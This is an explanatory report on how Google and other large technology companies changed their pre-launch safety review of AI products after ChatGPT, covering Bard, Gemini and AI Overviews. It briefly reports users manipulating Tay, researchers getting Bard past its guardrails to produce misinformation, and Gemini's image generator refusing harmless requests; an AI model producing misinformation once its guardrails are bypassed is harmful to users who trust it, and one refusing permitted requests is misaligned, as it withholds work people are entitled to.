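# How large technology companies reorganise around frontier AI, and what happens to safety review

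## What safety review covers before a launch

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the largest technology companies have repeatedly reorganised around frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon have merged research teams, replaced leaders and moved launch dates, partly in response to each other. All five are incumbents, meaning they already had large products and revenues that a new AI system could threaten. OpenAI started as their challenger and later had to respond to stronger rivals of its own.

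These companies also have procedures, usually called "safety review", for catching harm before a product reaches the public. Safety review covers three separate jobs: checking the product, testing the model inside it, and deciding whether to release it. A company can reduce one without changing the others, so a claim that it "cut safety testing" is unclear unless the reader knows which job it cut.

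### Product review, model evaluation and sign-off

In a launch review, the team that built a feature describes it to specialists in law, privacy, security, safety and ethics, who list the risks and the fixes they want. Most of this work is routine. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features that went through pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. Experts could hardly study each one from scratch, so employees answer a few factual questions, and a set of rules matches their answers to the requirements that apply.

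Microsoft's second, more demanding review track, called Sensitive Uses, covers cases where foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. More than 450 cases went through it in the same twelve months. One was Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and manage calendars for a user. Its team's safeguards included a rule that Cowork needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission.

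Model evaluation tests the model itself, regardless of which product will use it. Engineers run automated test sets, which are fixed collections of prompts whose answers software can score. Red teamers, who may be staff or outsiders, try to make the system fail or cause harm. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), one of the company's red teams completed over 350 exercises in 2025. Microsoft reports more than 100 "operations" for its own team that year, but the two figures may not be comparable, since an exercise and an operation may involve quite different amounts of work. Google also gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to its Gemini 3 model and obtained assessments of the model from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research.

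The review produces scores, a list of failures and usually a model card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Some companies call this a system card. Many developers also have a frontier safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. Evaluators compare the results with the policy's capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards.

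Microsoft's account of its image generator MAI-Image-1, launched in autumn 2025, gives a fair idea of how safety review works. The team first tested the model without filters and found that hostile prompts could produce some harmful images. Most of the work after that consisted of fixing problems and testing again. The team switched on filters for prompts and images, attacked the filtered system with an internal collection of adversarial prompts, added detectors for borderline cases, and ran a public benchmark on the improved version. A final round of child safety testing found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children even though the user hadn't mentioned them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it also blocked some harmless images.

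Safety testing before a launch can be extensive and still leave a lot out. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*, OpenAI brought in over 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, then used human ratings of the model's answers to train out many of the failures the experts found. But one of the testers, the Alignment Research Center, called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons".

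The last layer of review is sign-off authority, the power to approve, delay or refuse a launch after reading the findings. Google splits this authority between model releases, which a Launch Review forum at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, approves, and applications built on those models, which go through central expert reviews and forums of their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 separates advice from approval. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group also judges the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

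Microsoft's Responsible AI Council holds quarterly oversight meetings under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council can set policy, but it meets too rarely to rule on ten launches a day, so much more junior staff presumably make most release decisions. Microsoft has made a firmer promise about the gravest risks. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

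The company mostly decides what counts as "sufficiently". The US standards body NIST advises developers to weigh the consequences of failure in a go/no-go decision, but its framework does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out.

### What a rival's release can change

If a competitor releases a better product and managers want to respond quickly, they can change how long testing lasts, what the review covers, who signs off on the launch, or where reviewers sit in the organisation.

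Testing time runs from when a model is ready to test until its release. It is the easiest of these to measure, but it can be misleading because a team may have spent months testing earlier versions and only days on the final one.

Review scope means the risks, products and versions that a review covers. A company can narrow it without shortening any review, for instance by calling a release a "beta" or a "research demo" and holding it to lighter requirements. A less visible way is to change routing rules like Microsoft's, where rewording one question could move hundreds of launches to a lighter track without cancelling any tests. Microsoft says its recent rule changes match requirements to the launch, and it added quality checks alongside them.

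Sign-off authority can move from a committee to a single executive, or from a safety specialist to the manager responsible for the launch date. It can also formally stay with the same people while they come under more pressure to approve the launch.

Where reviewers sit in the organisation matters because it affects who sets their deadlines and pay. Reviewers inside a product group know the product well, but they report to someone who wants it launched. A central team is more independent but may hear about the product late, or not at all. Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until a dispute over a paper critical of large language models ended her time there. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, January 2023).

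A change in any of these need not make review worse. If a minor feature clears review in a day, specialists have more time for something like Cowork. But outsiders may be unable to tell a sensible clean-up of the process from a rushed one, at least until something goes wrong.

### Why incumbents held back before ChatGPT

In 2022 the big companies were not obviously behind OpenAI technically. Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the technology behind ChatGPT wasn't necessarily better than what Google and Meta had developed. He thought OpenAI's advantage came from releasing its models and spending two years collecting the public's ratings of their answers. The big companies had mostly stuck to papers, demonstrations and limited trials.

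Reputation was one reason, and the standard cautionary example was Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and its replies drew on its exchanges with users. Within hours, users had got it to post messages suggesting that Hitler was right and calling for a race war. Microsoft shut it down after about 16 hours, blamed trolls for attacking the service, and apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Much of the fault lay in letting the bot learn from strangers in public. Testing the model on its own with polite prompts could easily have missed the problem.

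In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta released a demo of Galactica, a language model trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised it as able to summarise academic literature, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia-style articles. Galactica also produced plausible falsehoods, some of them offensive, and Meta took the demo down on 17 November after three days, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The demo had a crude content filter that refused requests about "racism" and "AIDS", according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. The main complaint was about false statements, which a topic filter does not stop on permitted topics.

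Ross Taylor, one of Galactica's developers, said the team was overstretched, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. It had eight people, by his account about a tenth of what other language-model teams had at the time, and it released a demo of the base model "without checks", relying on four disclaimers about made-up content. Competition is a less obvious explanation, since ChatGPT did not yet exist. Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that Galactica had always been a research project, that the public had treated it as a product, and that Meta had failed to supply a guide to responsible use. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since people outside the company ignored the research label and an overstretched team had not allowed for that.

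When Meta released its Llama model in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said this was because of the reaction to Galactica. A week after the release, someone leaked the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it.

ChatGPT made things up too, but its users forgave it. A Google employee attributed this to OpenAI having "fewer sins to pay for" than the incumbents. Google also had advertising revenue to protect, because a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less space for advertisements. Its staff worried about liability if that answer was harmful or plagiarised. With so many users, even a low error rate would produce many wrong answers. Microsoft's consumer products now receive over 50 million health questions a day, so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean over 50,000 wrong answers daily. Meta was also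 bound by a 2011 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission on user data, and its compliance staff checked new products against it.

Gebru did not think any of this was evidence of strong safety review. In her reading, Google was slow because it had too little to gain from risking its reputation, and the people warning of harm never had much power. If she is right, safety review was easier before ChatGPT because caution was also in the company's financial interest. Others in the field thought the caution was mistaken, because only public release, after some work on the predictable risks, would show what harms occurred in practice.

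### An illustration: six weeks of testing cut to one

In this hypothetical schedule, a company has a new model ready to test and plans to release it in six weeks. It spends the first two weeks on automated tests and internal red teaming. Outside testing and a study with human participants run from the second week to the fourth. The last two weeks are for fixes, retesting and the release decision. Then a rival launches, and management moves the release to the end of the first week.

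| Work | Assumed time | What happens in the one-week version |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test sets | 2 days | Fits, once |
| Internal red teaming | 2 weeks | Shrinks to about 4 days |
| Outside testers | 3 weeks, including one to arrange access | Does not fit |
| Study with human participants | 3 weeks to recruit, run and analyse | Does not fit |
| Fixes and retesting | 2 weeks | A quick filter change at most, with no full retest |

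More money doesn't speed up the work in the lower rows much. A company can rent more computers and finish the automated tests overnight, but outsiders need contracts and access, and participants need recruiting. Before Microsoft released Copilot Health, a service for medical questions, more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries and members of the public helped evaluate it, a group that would take more than a working week to assemble.

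The surviving tests are also the ones best suited to faults that somebody has already thought of, because a fixed test set contains only the questions its writers put there. Microsoft's own researchers have found significant gaps in the validity of common red-teaming metrics, and in evaluations where one AI system grades another. So the executive who signs off on Friday has less evidence, and weaker evidence. The most serious loss may be the retest, because teams find the side effects of a fix by running the tests again. For example, the fix that reduced unrequested children in MAI-Image-1's pictures also blocked innocent pictures.

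Companies can partly make up for shorter testing before a launch. Outside testers can start on an earlier version, though the final one may behave differently. Companies can also release in stages. Copilot Cowork entered an early-access programme in late March 2026 and became generally available in June, which gave Microsoft some weeks of feedback from limited use. A staged release recovers information that shorter testing misses, but the first users do part of the testing.

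### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders seldom see a real calendar like this one, so they rely on leaked documents and the recollections of staff. The January 2023 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer drew on accounts from six current and former employees of Google and Meta, some of them anonymous because they weren't authorised to speak. For Google's "code red", the emergency push that followed ChatGPT, it relied on a New York Times report. People who talk to reporters are hardly a random sample of a company's staff. Many have lost an argument inside the company, and although they may have been right, readers usually hear only their side.

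The companies' replies tend to be too general to show whether they have shortened their testing. Pineau said Meta was always looking to keep its review processes efficient, but the priority was to make the right decisions. Google spokesperson Lily Lin said the company continued to test its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

Official reports give more detail, but companies choose what to include. Microsoft's count of 2,500 reviews shows how busy its reviewers were, but the number of launches they delayed or stopped would be far more informative. The framework OpenAI published in April 2025 did not identify the members of its Safety Advisory Group, as *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out. Without names, it is hard to tell whether the advisers also run the products they advise on.

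Successful reviews are the hardest to find because stopping a bad launch leaves no incident to report and gives the staff involved little reason to leak. The known cases therefore overrepresent failures, by an amount nobody can estimate. *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, published by Biometric Update in May 2023, includes one of the few exceptions. Microsoft said that its reviews had led it to turn down certain AI applications, though its own statement is the only evidence for this.

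## Google, 2022 to 2024: ChatGPT and the launch of Bard

Unusually, Google has published some of its reasons for holding back AI products. In the years before ChatGPT, it withheld an image generator and a chatbot from the public, and official reports and former employees explain a fair amount about why. Those two decisions are the best available baseline for judging what Google did once it had to respond to a rival.

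### Review under the AI Principles

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage. The principles set seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and ruled out four kinds of application, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Nextgov's *Google Created a ‘Responsible Innovation Team’* (2018) describes how Google applied them. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, senior experts from across the company advised on technical questions, and a council of executives handled the hardest cases. By December 2018, Google had made more than 100 assessments.

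By 2022 a team with a new AI feature could take questions to experts at office hours, ask for fairness testing, and request a formal review before launch. Reviewers estimated risk by multiplying the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). This calculation must have been less exact than it looks, since nobody had good estimates of how often a chatbot the public had never used would cause harm. Reviewers also weighed the harm of not launching, for example when a medical tool might help patients who had no good alternative. They could approve a product, approve it with conditions, or refuse. Cases that might affect several product areas went up to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior research, product and business leaders.

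The weak point was that review was largely left to the teams. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* said that a team could "request" a review, and two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in Google's cloud business (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, republished by Insurance Journal, 2023). Reviews were required for research papers and for research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children. So Google checked what its employees published about language models more strictly than it checked most products. In January 2022 it refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, publish a paper arguing that the largest models carry unusual privacy and security risks. He released it through his university instead.

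Leaked claims and official descriptions agree here, which they usually don't, so this is one of the firmer facts about Google's process. In many cases, a product team in a hurry could avoid an ethics review by not asking for one, without needing a new fast track.

When teams did ask for a review, it could be thorough. The best-documented refusal concerns Imagen, a model that makes images from text. Reviewers worried about pornography, stereotypes and fake pictures of real people, so Google at first blocked the model from drawing people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, especially because other companies' models did draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and checked whether existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. It could, and Google relaxed the rule to allow people without realistic faces. But Imagen still tended to give people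 lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, and Google decided not to release it.

### Why LaMDA stayed inside

Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, joined him, and they renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. The team wanted at least a limited release. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, told The Wall Street Journal that Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. Fox Business also ran the Journal's account, as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

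De Freitas and Shazeer next tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives did not release a public demo. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked them to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and started their own chatbot company.

Google's explanation was that there is a large gap between an interesting prototype and a product that people can safely use every day. By the end of 2022, LaMDA had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews, and consumers could try a limited version in the AI Test Kitchen app.

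Current and former employees told the Journal that executives also feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, said Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 and dropped the idea when his claim caused a controversy inside the company. Google fired him and said his concerns had no merit. If Lemoine is right about the launch, fear of a scandal stopped it, although people usually credit safety review with such decisions.

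The eleven reviews show that Google knew a great deal about LaMDA's faults before ChatGPT appeared, but not that review kept LaMDA from the public. Newsio (2022) reported that in December 2022 Jeff Dean, who ran AI research, told employees that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because it had more "reputational risk". Before ChatGPT, safety and reputation had both been reasons to wait, but after it appeared, waiting also began to damage Google's reputation.

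### The code red

Google's Advanced Technology Review Council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release to go through the company's AI plans. At a meeting in this period, possibly the same one, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the council that Pichai was pushing hard for releases. Walker asked members for their concerns and told them to fast-track AI projects. Some replied that they would keep to their safety standards. Jen Gennai, the director of the Responsible Innovation team, described the meeting to her staff in a recording that The New York Times reviewed for an article, which Communications Today also published as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The council had the final decision on the most important AI launches, and its members now knew what answer the chief executive wanted before they reviewed a product.

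That month Google's management declared its "code red". People from research, Trust and Safety and other departments were to help develop new AI prototypes and products until a conference the following May, 9to5Google reported, citing the Times. The evidence was better than for most such stories because the newspaper had internal memos and audio, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. Pichai later denied having declared a code red, according to Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI*, but it matters little who used the phrase.

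The transfer of Trust and Safety staff could have weakened review if they went to build features, since fewer people would have been left to check those features. It could have helped if they did safety work inside the new product teams, where they may have caught problems earlier than a central team would. Google has not published how many people moved or what they did. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Decoder, Google wanted generative AI in every product with more than a billion users within months.

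In January 2023 the Times obtained a slide presentation with the most detailed plan for the review process. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Khaleej Times, which reprinted the Times article, lists three changes to the approval process for such products.

The first was the "Green Lane", a fast-track process that pushed the employees who check fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. The published details include neither the entry conditions nor any deadlines, though the process could be harmless if only simple products qualified. Google also planned to find ways for teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews. Finally, Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that this obviously meant "increase", and promised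 that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that OpenAI had a code red of its own in December 2025.

Altman's reading of the word seems right, although he was a competitor. Google prioritised accuracy, safety and keeping out misinformation for the chatbot search demonstration, but it set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to "curb" hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the primary risks, all of which could lead to legal action against Google.

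According to the same article, Google's software for detecting hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content did worse than OpenAI's in every category, in a comparison that Google compiled using OpenAI's self-reported figures. At the time, Google was planning to loosen its checks before release, which would make it depend more on these filters afterwards.

Google scored products on several categories before launch. In a meeting that December, Gennai told her team that child safety would still need 100 percent, but on fairness "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". It isn't clear what the percentages measured, or whether any product launched at 80. But Gennai was responsible for the AI Principles reviews, so her telling reviewers to expect a lower threshold is stronger evidence than a complaint from a colleague who had lost an argument.

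The responsible AI team also lost at least three members, including its head of governance and programs, when Google and Alphabet cut about 12,000 jobs in January. Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles.

Some people thought the old process was not worth defending. Before the code red, Google's engineers had trouble getting access to the company's best models, and one former employee said they often experimented with other companies' models first. Leadership had turned down Nemade's chatbot, and he saw "some positive changes" in the new urgency. Google had learned little from a chatbot that few people could use, and some employees thought public feedback would improve the technology faster than more internal discussion.

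### Bard

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot. Pichai, Google's chief executive, called Bard "experimental" in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023) and opened it to trusted testers. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Google releases ChatGPT rival AI 'Bard' to early testers* (2023), he promised to combine their feedback with internal testing so that Bard's answers would meet "a high bar for quality, safety, and groundedness", meaning that they would be based on real information.

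Google missed a factual error in its own promotional material, where a Bard answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken that picture with another telescope in 2004. The press noticed the error on 8 February, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Investors were presumably reacting to the chance that Google would lose its hold on search rather than to the error itself.

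The date of Microsoft's event makes haste a plausible cause of the error. But an AI Principles review assesses a product's risks and would not normally check the astronomy in an advertisement. An employee could have caught the error with a ten-minute web search. It was harder to stop language models from inventing answers when they lack information, a problem Google had been working on in LaMDA for years.

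Employees often saw the same behaviour when Google asked them to test Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said some of its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message in February that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. At a company meeting soon afterwards, employees asked why Google would apply a technology that is bad at facts to search. According to Fortune (2023), Jack Krawczyk, who was in charge of the product, answered that "Bard is not search", then conceded that Google couldn't stop people from using it that way. The concession weakened his answer, because a review has to assess a product's factual accuracy if people will use it to look up facts.

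In March two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation and recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled her reviewers. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She said the reviewers were not supposed to recommend whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

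These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone can add risks to a list and also rate the risks as less severe. Gennai gave a reason for leaving out the recommendation, which is not a denial that she removed it. The senior leaders also had the authority to decide, because Google's written procedure already gave executives the final say on products of this reach.

The more important change was in what reviewers could tell executives. Under the process Google described in 2022, a review could end in "non-approval", but according to Gennai, reviewers could only list risks when the product was an experiment. The executives who approved Bard may therefore never have read that two of the company's own specialists would have stopped it. If they had, they might well have launched it anyway, but they would have had to disagree with those specialists.

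Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, 111 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Calling Bard an "experiment" did some good, because Google could limit access and warn users, and it said it had chosen a limited release because of the internal debates. The label also suited Google's leaders, who, employees told Bloomberg, expected the public to forgive the shortcomings of anything called an experiment. Google (2023) still called Bard an experiment in an explainer updated in October 2023, by which time people in most of the world could use it.

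*With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* (Prakash, 2023) reports that a research group got Bard to produce misinformation on eight out of ten topics two weeks after the launch. Because the testers were trying to make Bard fail, the result is weak evidence of what ordinary users saw, but it suggests that the stronger guardrails were still easy to get around.

The reviewers, thousands of employees and the senior leaders all knew that Bard made things up, so faster review did not cause its false answers to be overlooked. Another month of testing would probably have found more of the same faults. Google launched Bard because its leaders had come to accept a risk that they had refused to take with LaMDA. Some employees agreed with the decision because they considered Bard safer than competing chatbots.

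### The DeepMind merger and Gemini's images of people

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups. Google Brain, where much of the company's work on language models had taken place, joined DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, took charge of the combined Google DeepMind. In May Google moved Bard from LaMDA to another model, PaLM 2. In December Bard began to run on the Gemini family of models, and Google later renamed the chatbot Gemini too. Pichai later said the merger had helped accelerate the models' development.

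The merger didn't change review directly, but it made a single laboratory, working to a single deadline, responsible for the company's most important models. Google did add some testing in the same period. It set up a dedicated AI Red Team and held an internal event at which hundreds of security, safety and responsible AI experts had over 2,600 conversations with a language model, or about a dozen each at most, according to a Google document. The exercise was useful but small compared with the number of questions the public would ask in an hour.

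In February 2024 users found that Gemini's image generator added racial diversity where it made no sense, including in pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", as Mammoth Times quoted him. He added that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

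In 2022, reviewers found that Imagen, Google's image model, drew too many people with light skin. By 2024 developers had a correction for this, which caused the Gemini scandal. Testers presumably checked whether Gemini still underrepresented people with darker skin, and it didn't. They could have checked for the opposite error with a few prompts about Vikings or popes.

In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee criticised the way Google organised its reviews. Fairness staff could ask to test a product, but they worked under different leaders from the product teams, which could refuse. Department heads could change who carried out a review, so some reviewers assessed technology they did not understand. Promotion depended on launches. The source also said that executives had taken shortcuts after the code red.

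This account comes from one anonymous source, who spoke to an outlet mainly interested in Google's politics. The claim that teams could refuse testing is still easy to believe, because Google itself had described the reviews as something a team could request. The claim also weakens the case against the code red. If product teams could already refuse testing before ChatGPT, the emergency just gave them a stronger reason to do so.

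Of Google's public failures in these years, the image generator's is the one to which rushed review most plausibly contributed. Unlike Bard's fabrications, the fault was new, easy to find, and fixable before launch. But a longer schedule would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to test for other problems, because further tests for the old bias would have kept producing good results.

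### The Responsible AI teams move

Two months after the pause, Google reorganised the reviewers. In *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees published in April 2024, Pichai announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in testing. Pichai said the changes would clarify responsibility at every level and strengthen feedback between models, products and users. He also said Google was standardising launch requirements for AI features.

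There is a good argument for having specialists work beside the people who tune the models. The Gemini fault came from tuning, and specialists who are close by can object while there is still time to change it. A team elsewhere in the company mostly sees a finished model and can recommend a filter. Closer teams also learn about models earlier, which would have addressed the old complaint that ethics staff were lucky to be invited to meetings.

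The move made these teams less independent, because they now reported within the laboratory that had to deliver Gemini. Google introduced the reorganisation as a way to improve "velocity and execution", and Pichai's note did not give the teams any power to delay a model. Google did keep some of its reviewers, the central Trust and Safety group, at some distance from the laboratory. Whether the arrangement strengthened the teams that moved would depend on what happened when they disagreed with a release date, and no public record of such a disagreement came with the announcement. Google moved its responsibility team again in August 2026.

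The standardised launch requirements may have been the more valuable change. If every AI feature had to meet them, a product team could no longer skip a check by not requesting it. Pichai gave the requirements one sentence and did not say which checks they included or who could grant exceptions.

This was also the second time in under two years that Google had moved its reviewers. In 2022 it put the central Responsible Innovation team into its company-wide compliance office, and called this a milestone in the maturity of its governance. Compliance staff are further from the products and more independent of them. In 2024 Google moved some reviewers in the other direction, and presented that as an improvement too.

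### AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short answers written by a model, above ordinary search results in the United States. Within days users were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza to keep the cheese from sliding off, and eating a small rock every day. A New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later called the launch "a desperate move to play catch up" with an "unpolished" product.

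The schedule only partly supports that description. Google had offered an earlier version to volunteers since May 2023, so people had used the feature for about a year before the general launch. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, said the company had also red-teamed it and tested it on samples of typical searches.

She said the errors occurred because almost nobody had asked some of the questions before, and the few web pages on the subject were jokes. The advice about rocks came from a satirical article, and the glue came from a comment in an online forum. Bard had made things up when it lacked information, and the usual remedy for that is to have the model draw on web pages. AI Overviews already did this, but it presented jokes from those pages as serious answers.

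Google's review had missed cases that combined an unusual question with an unserious source. More time might have turned up a few, since cheese sliding off a pizza is a common problem. But Google handles billions of searches a day, and a year of testing had not found these cases, so faster review is a poor explanation for the errors in AI Overviews. Competition may have affected the decision to release the feature to everyone, including people who had never asked for it, instead of continuing to expand the voluntary trial.

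Google kept the feature but restricted its use of satire and forum posts and showed AI answers for fewer kinds of question. In May 2026 it was redesigning its search box to allow long conversations with a chatbot, according to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026), and its Gemini chatbot had 900 million regular users. That month Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, argued that because of its brand, Google had needed to let a competitor go first and get people used to less reliable information, according to Semafor's *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*. His argument has some merit, because users had learned to expect mistakes from chatbots by the time Google's made them. But it is a generous account, because Google declared an emergency during that period to catch up.

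## Google, 2025 to 2026: Gemini and the responsibility team

Google called Bard an experiment in 2023, when it was well behind OpenAI, and used the same label in 2025 for a model that it said outperformed all others. Over the next eighteen months Google took the lead, lost it and reorganised its AI laboratory, but being ahead did not by itself improve its safety reporting.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro comes out before its model card

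Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without publishing a model card. It claimed that the model outperformed competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". A six-page card followed three weeks later, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), and one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report came out in late June.

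Google had promised more than this at a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, where it committed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government safety institutes had taken part in the testing. Google said in its defence that the March release was experimental. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, explained that the company publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next one would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google decides when a preview ends, so under this rule it also decides when the full report is due.

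The defence has some merit, because a preview changes as feedback comes in, and a long report on the March version might have described a model that nobody was using by summer. But people who used the preview in March were exposed to whatever faults it had then. Google could also have published a short card on the first day and revised it later, since its card carried a notice that the company might update it.

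In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also complained that the card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations, and that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. After the letter, five months after the model's release, Google told Fortune that the institute and other third parties do test its models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

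None of this shows that Google cut its testing. It may have finished the tests in March and been slow to write them up, or it may still have been testing while the public used the model. The signatories asked Google to name the outside testers for every release and give exact testing timelines, which would have shown which of these happened. They also wanted it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a set timetable.

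Lord Browne of Ladyton, one of the signatories, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treat such commitments as optional. Competition is a plausible motive for the delay, because a company that has just overtaken its rivals wants customers to try its model before the rivals respond. But the card may also have been late because nobody at Google had made it a condition of launch, which would have left its writers with no particular reason to finish on time.

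### Gemini 3 and a separate safety report

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a separate document on dangerous capabilities, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on such capabilities. The assessment covered information about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research, where the worry is that a model could speed up the development of more powerful models. Google also included what it called an exploratory approach to misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

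Google's staff work out the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identify the minimum set of abilities a model would need for each. Google calls these capability thresholds "critical capability levels". They are more useful to an outsider than a list of test scores, because a score means little unless somebody has said in advance what score would be alarming.

Gemini 3 briefly put Google ahead of its competitors and prompted OpenAI's code red. That lead may not be why Google documented Gemini 3 better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had also claimed a lead with the earlier model and published its model card three weeks late. The lawmakers' protest, only three months before Gemini 3, may explain the improvement just as well.

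### Gemini 3.5 Pro: announced, delayed, shelved

Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro at its I/O conference in May 2026 and promised to release it the following month. It missed that date and another in mid-July. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the model had missed three deadlines by early August, although Google had released several smaller "Flash" models in the meantime. 肖 (2026) reported in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, an analysis on the Chinese news site ifeng, that Google had also postponed Gemini 4 twice. United Daily News reported in October 2026 that Google had shelved 3.5 Pro.

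The insiders who explained the delay to reporters blamed the model's quality. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that Google had failed to prioritise coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on coding and agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Reuters reported that Google delayed the flagship model by two months after internal tests showed it lagging in areas such as coding (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). A Google spokesperson acknowledged the weakness and told Fortune that the model was in testing.

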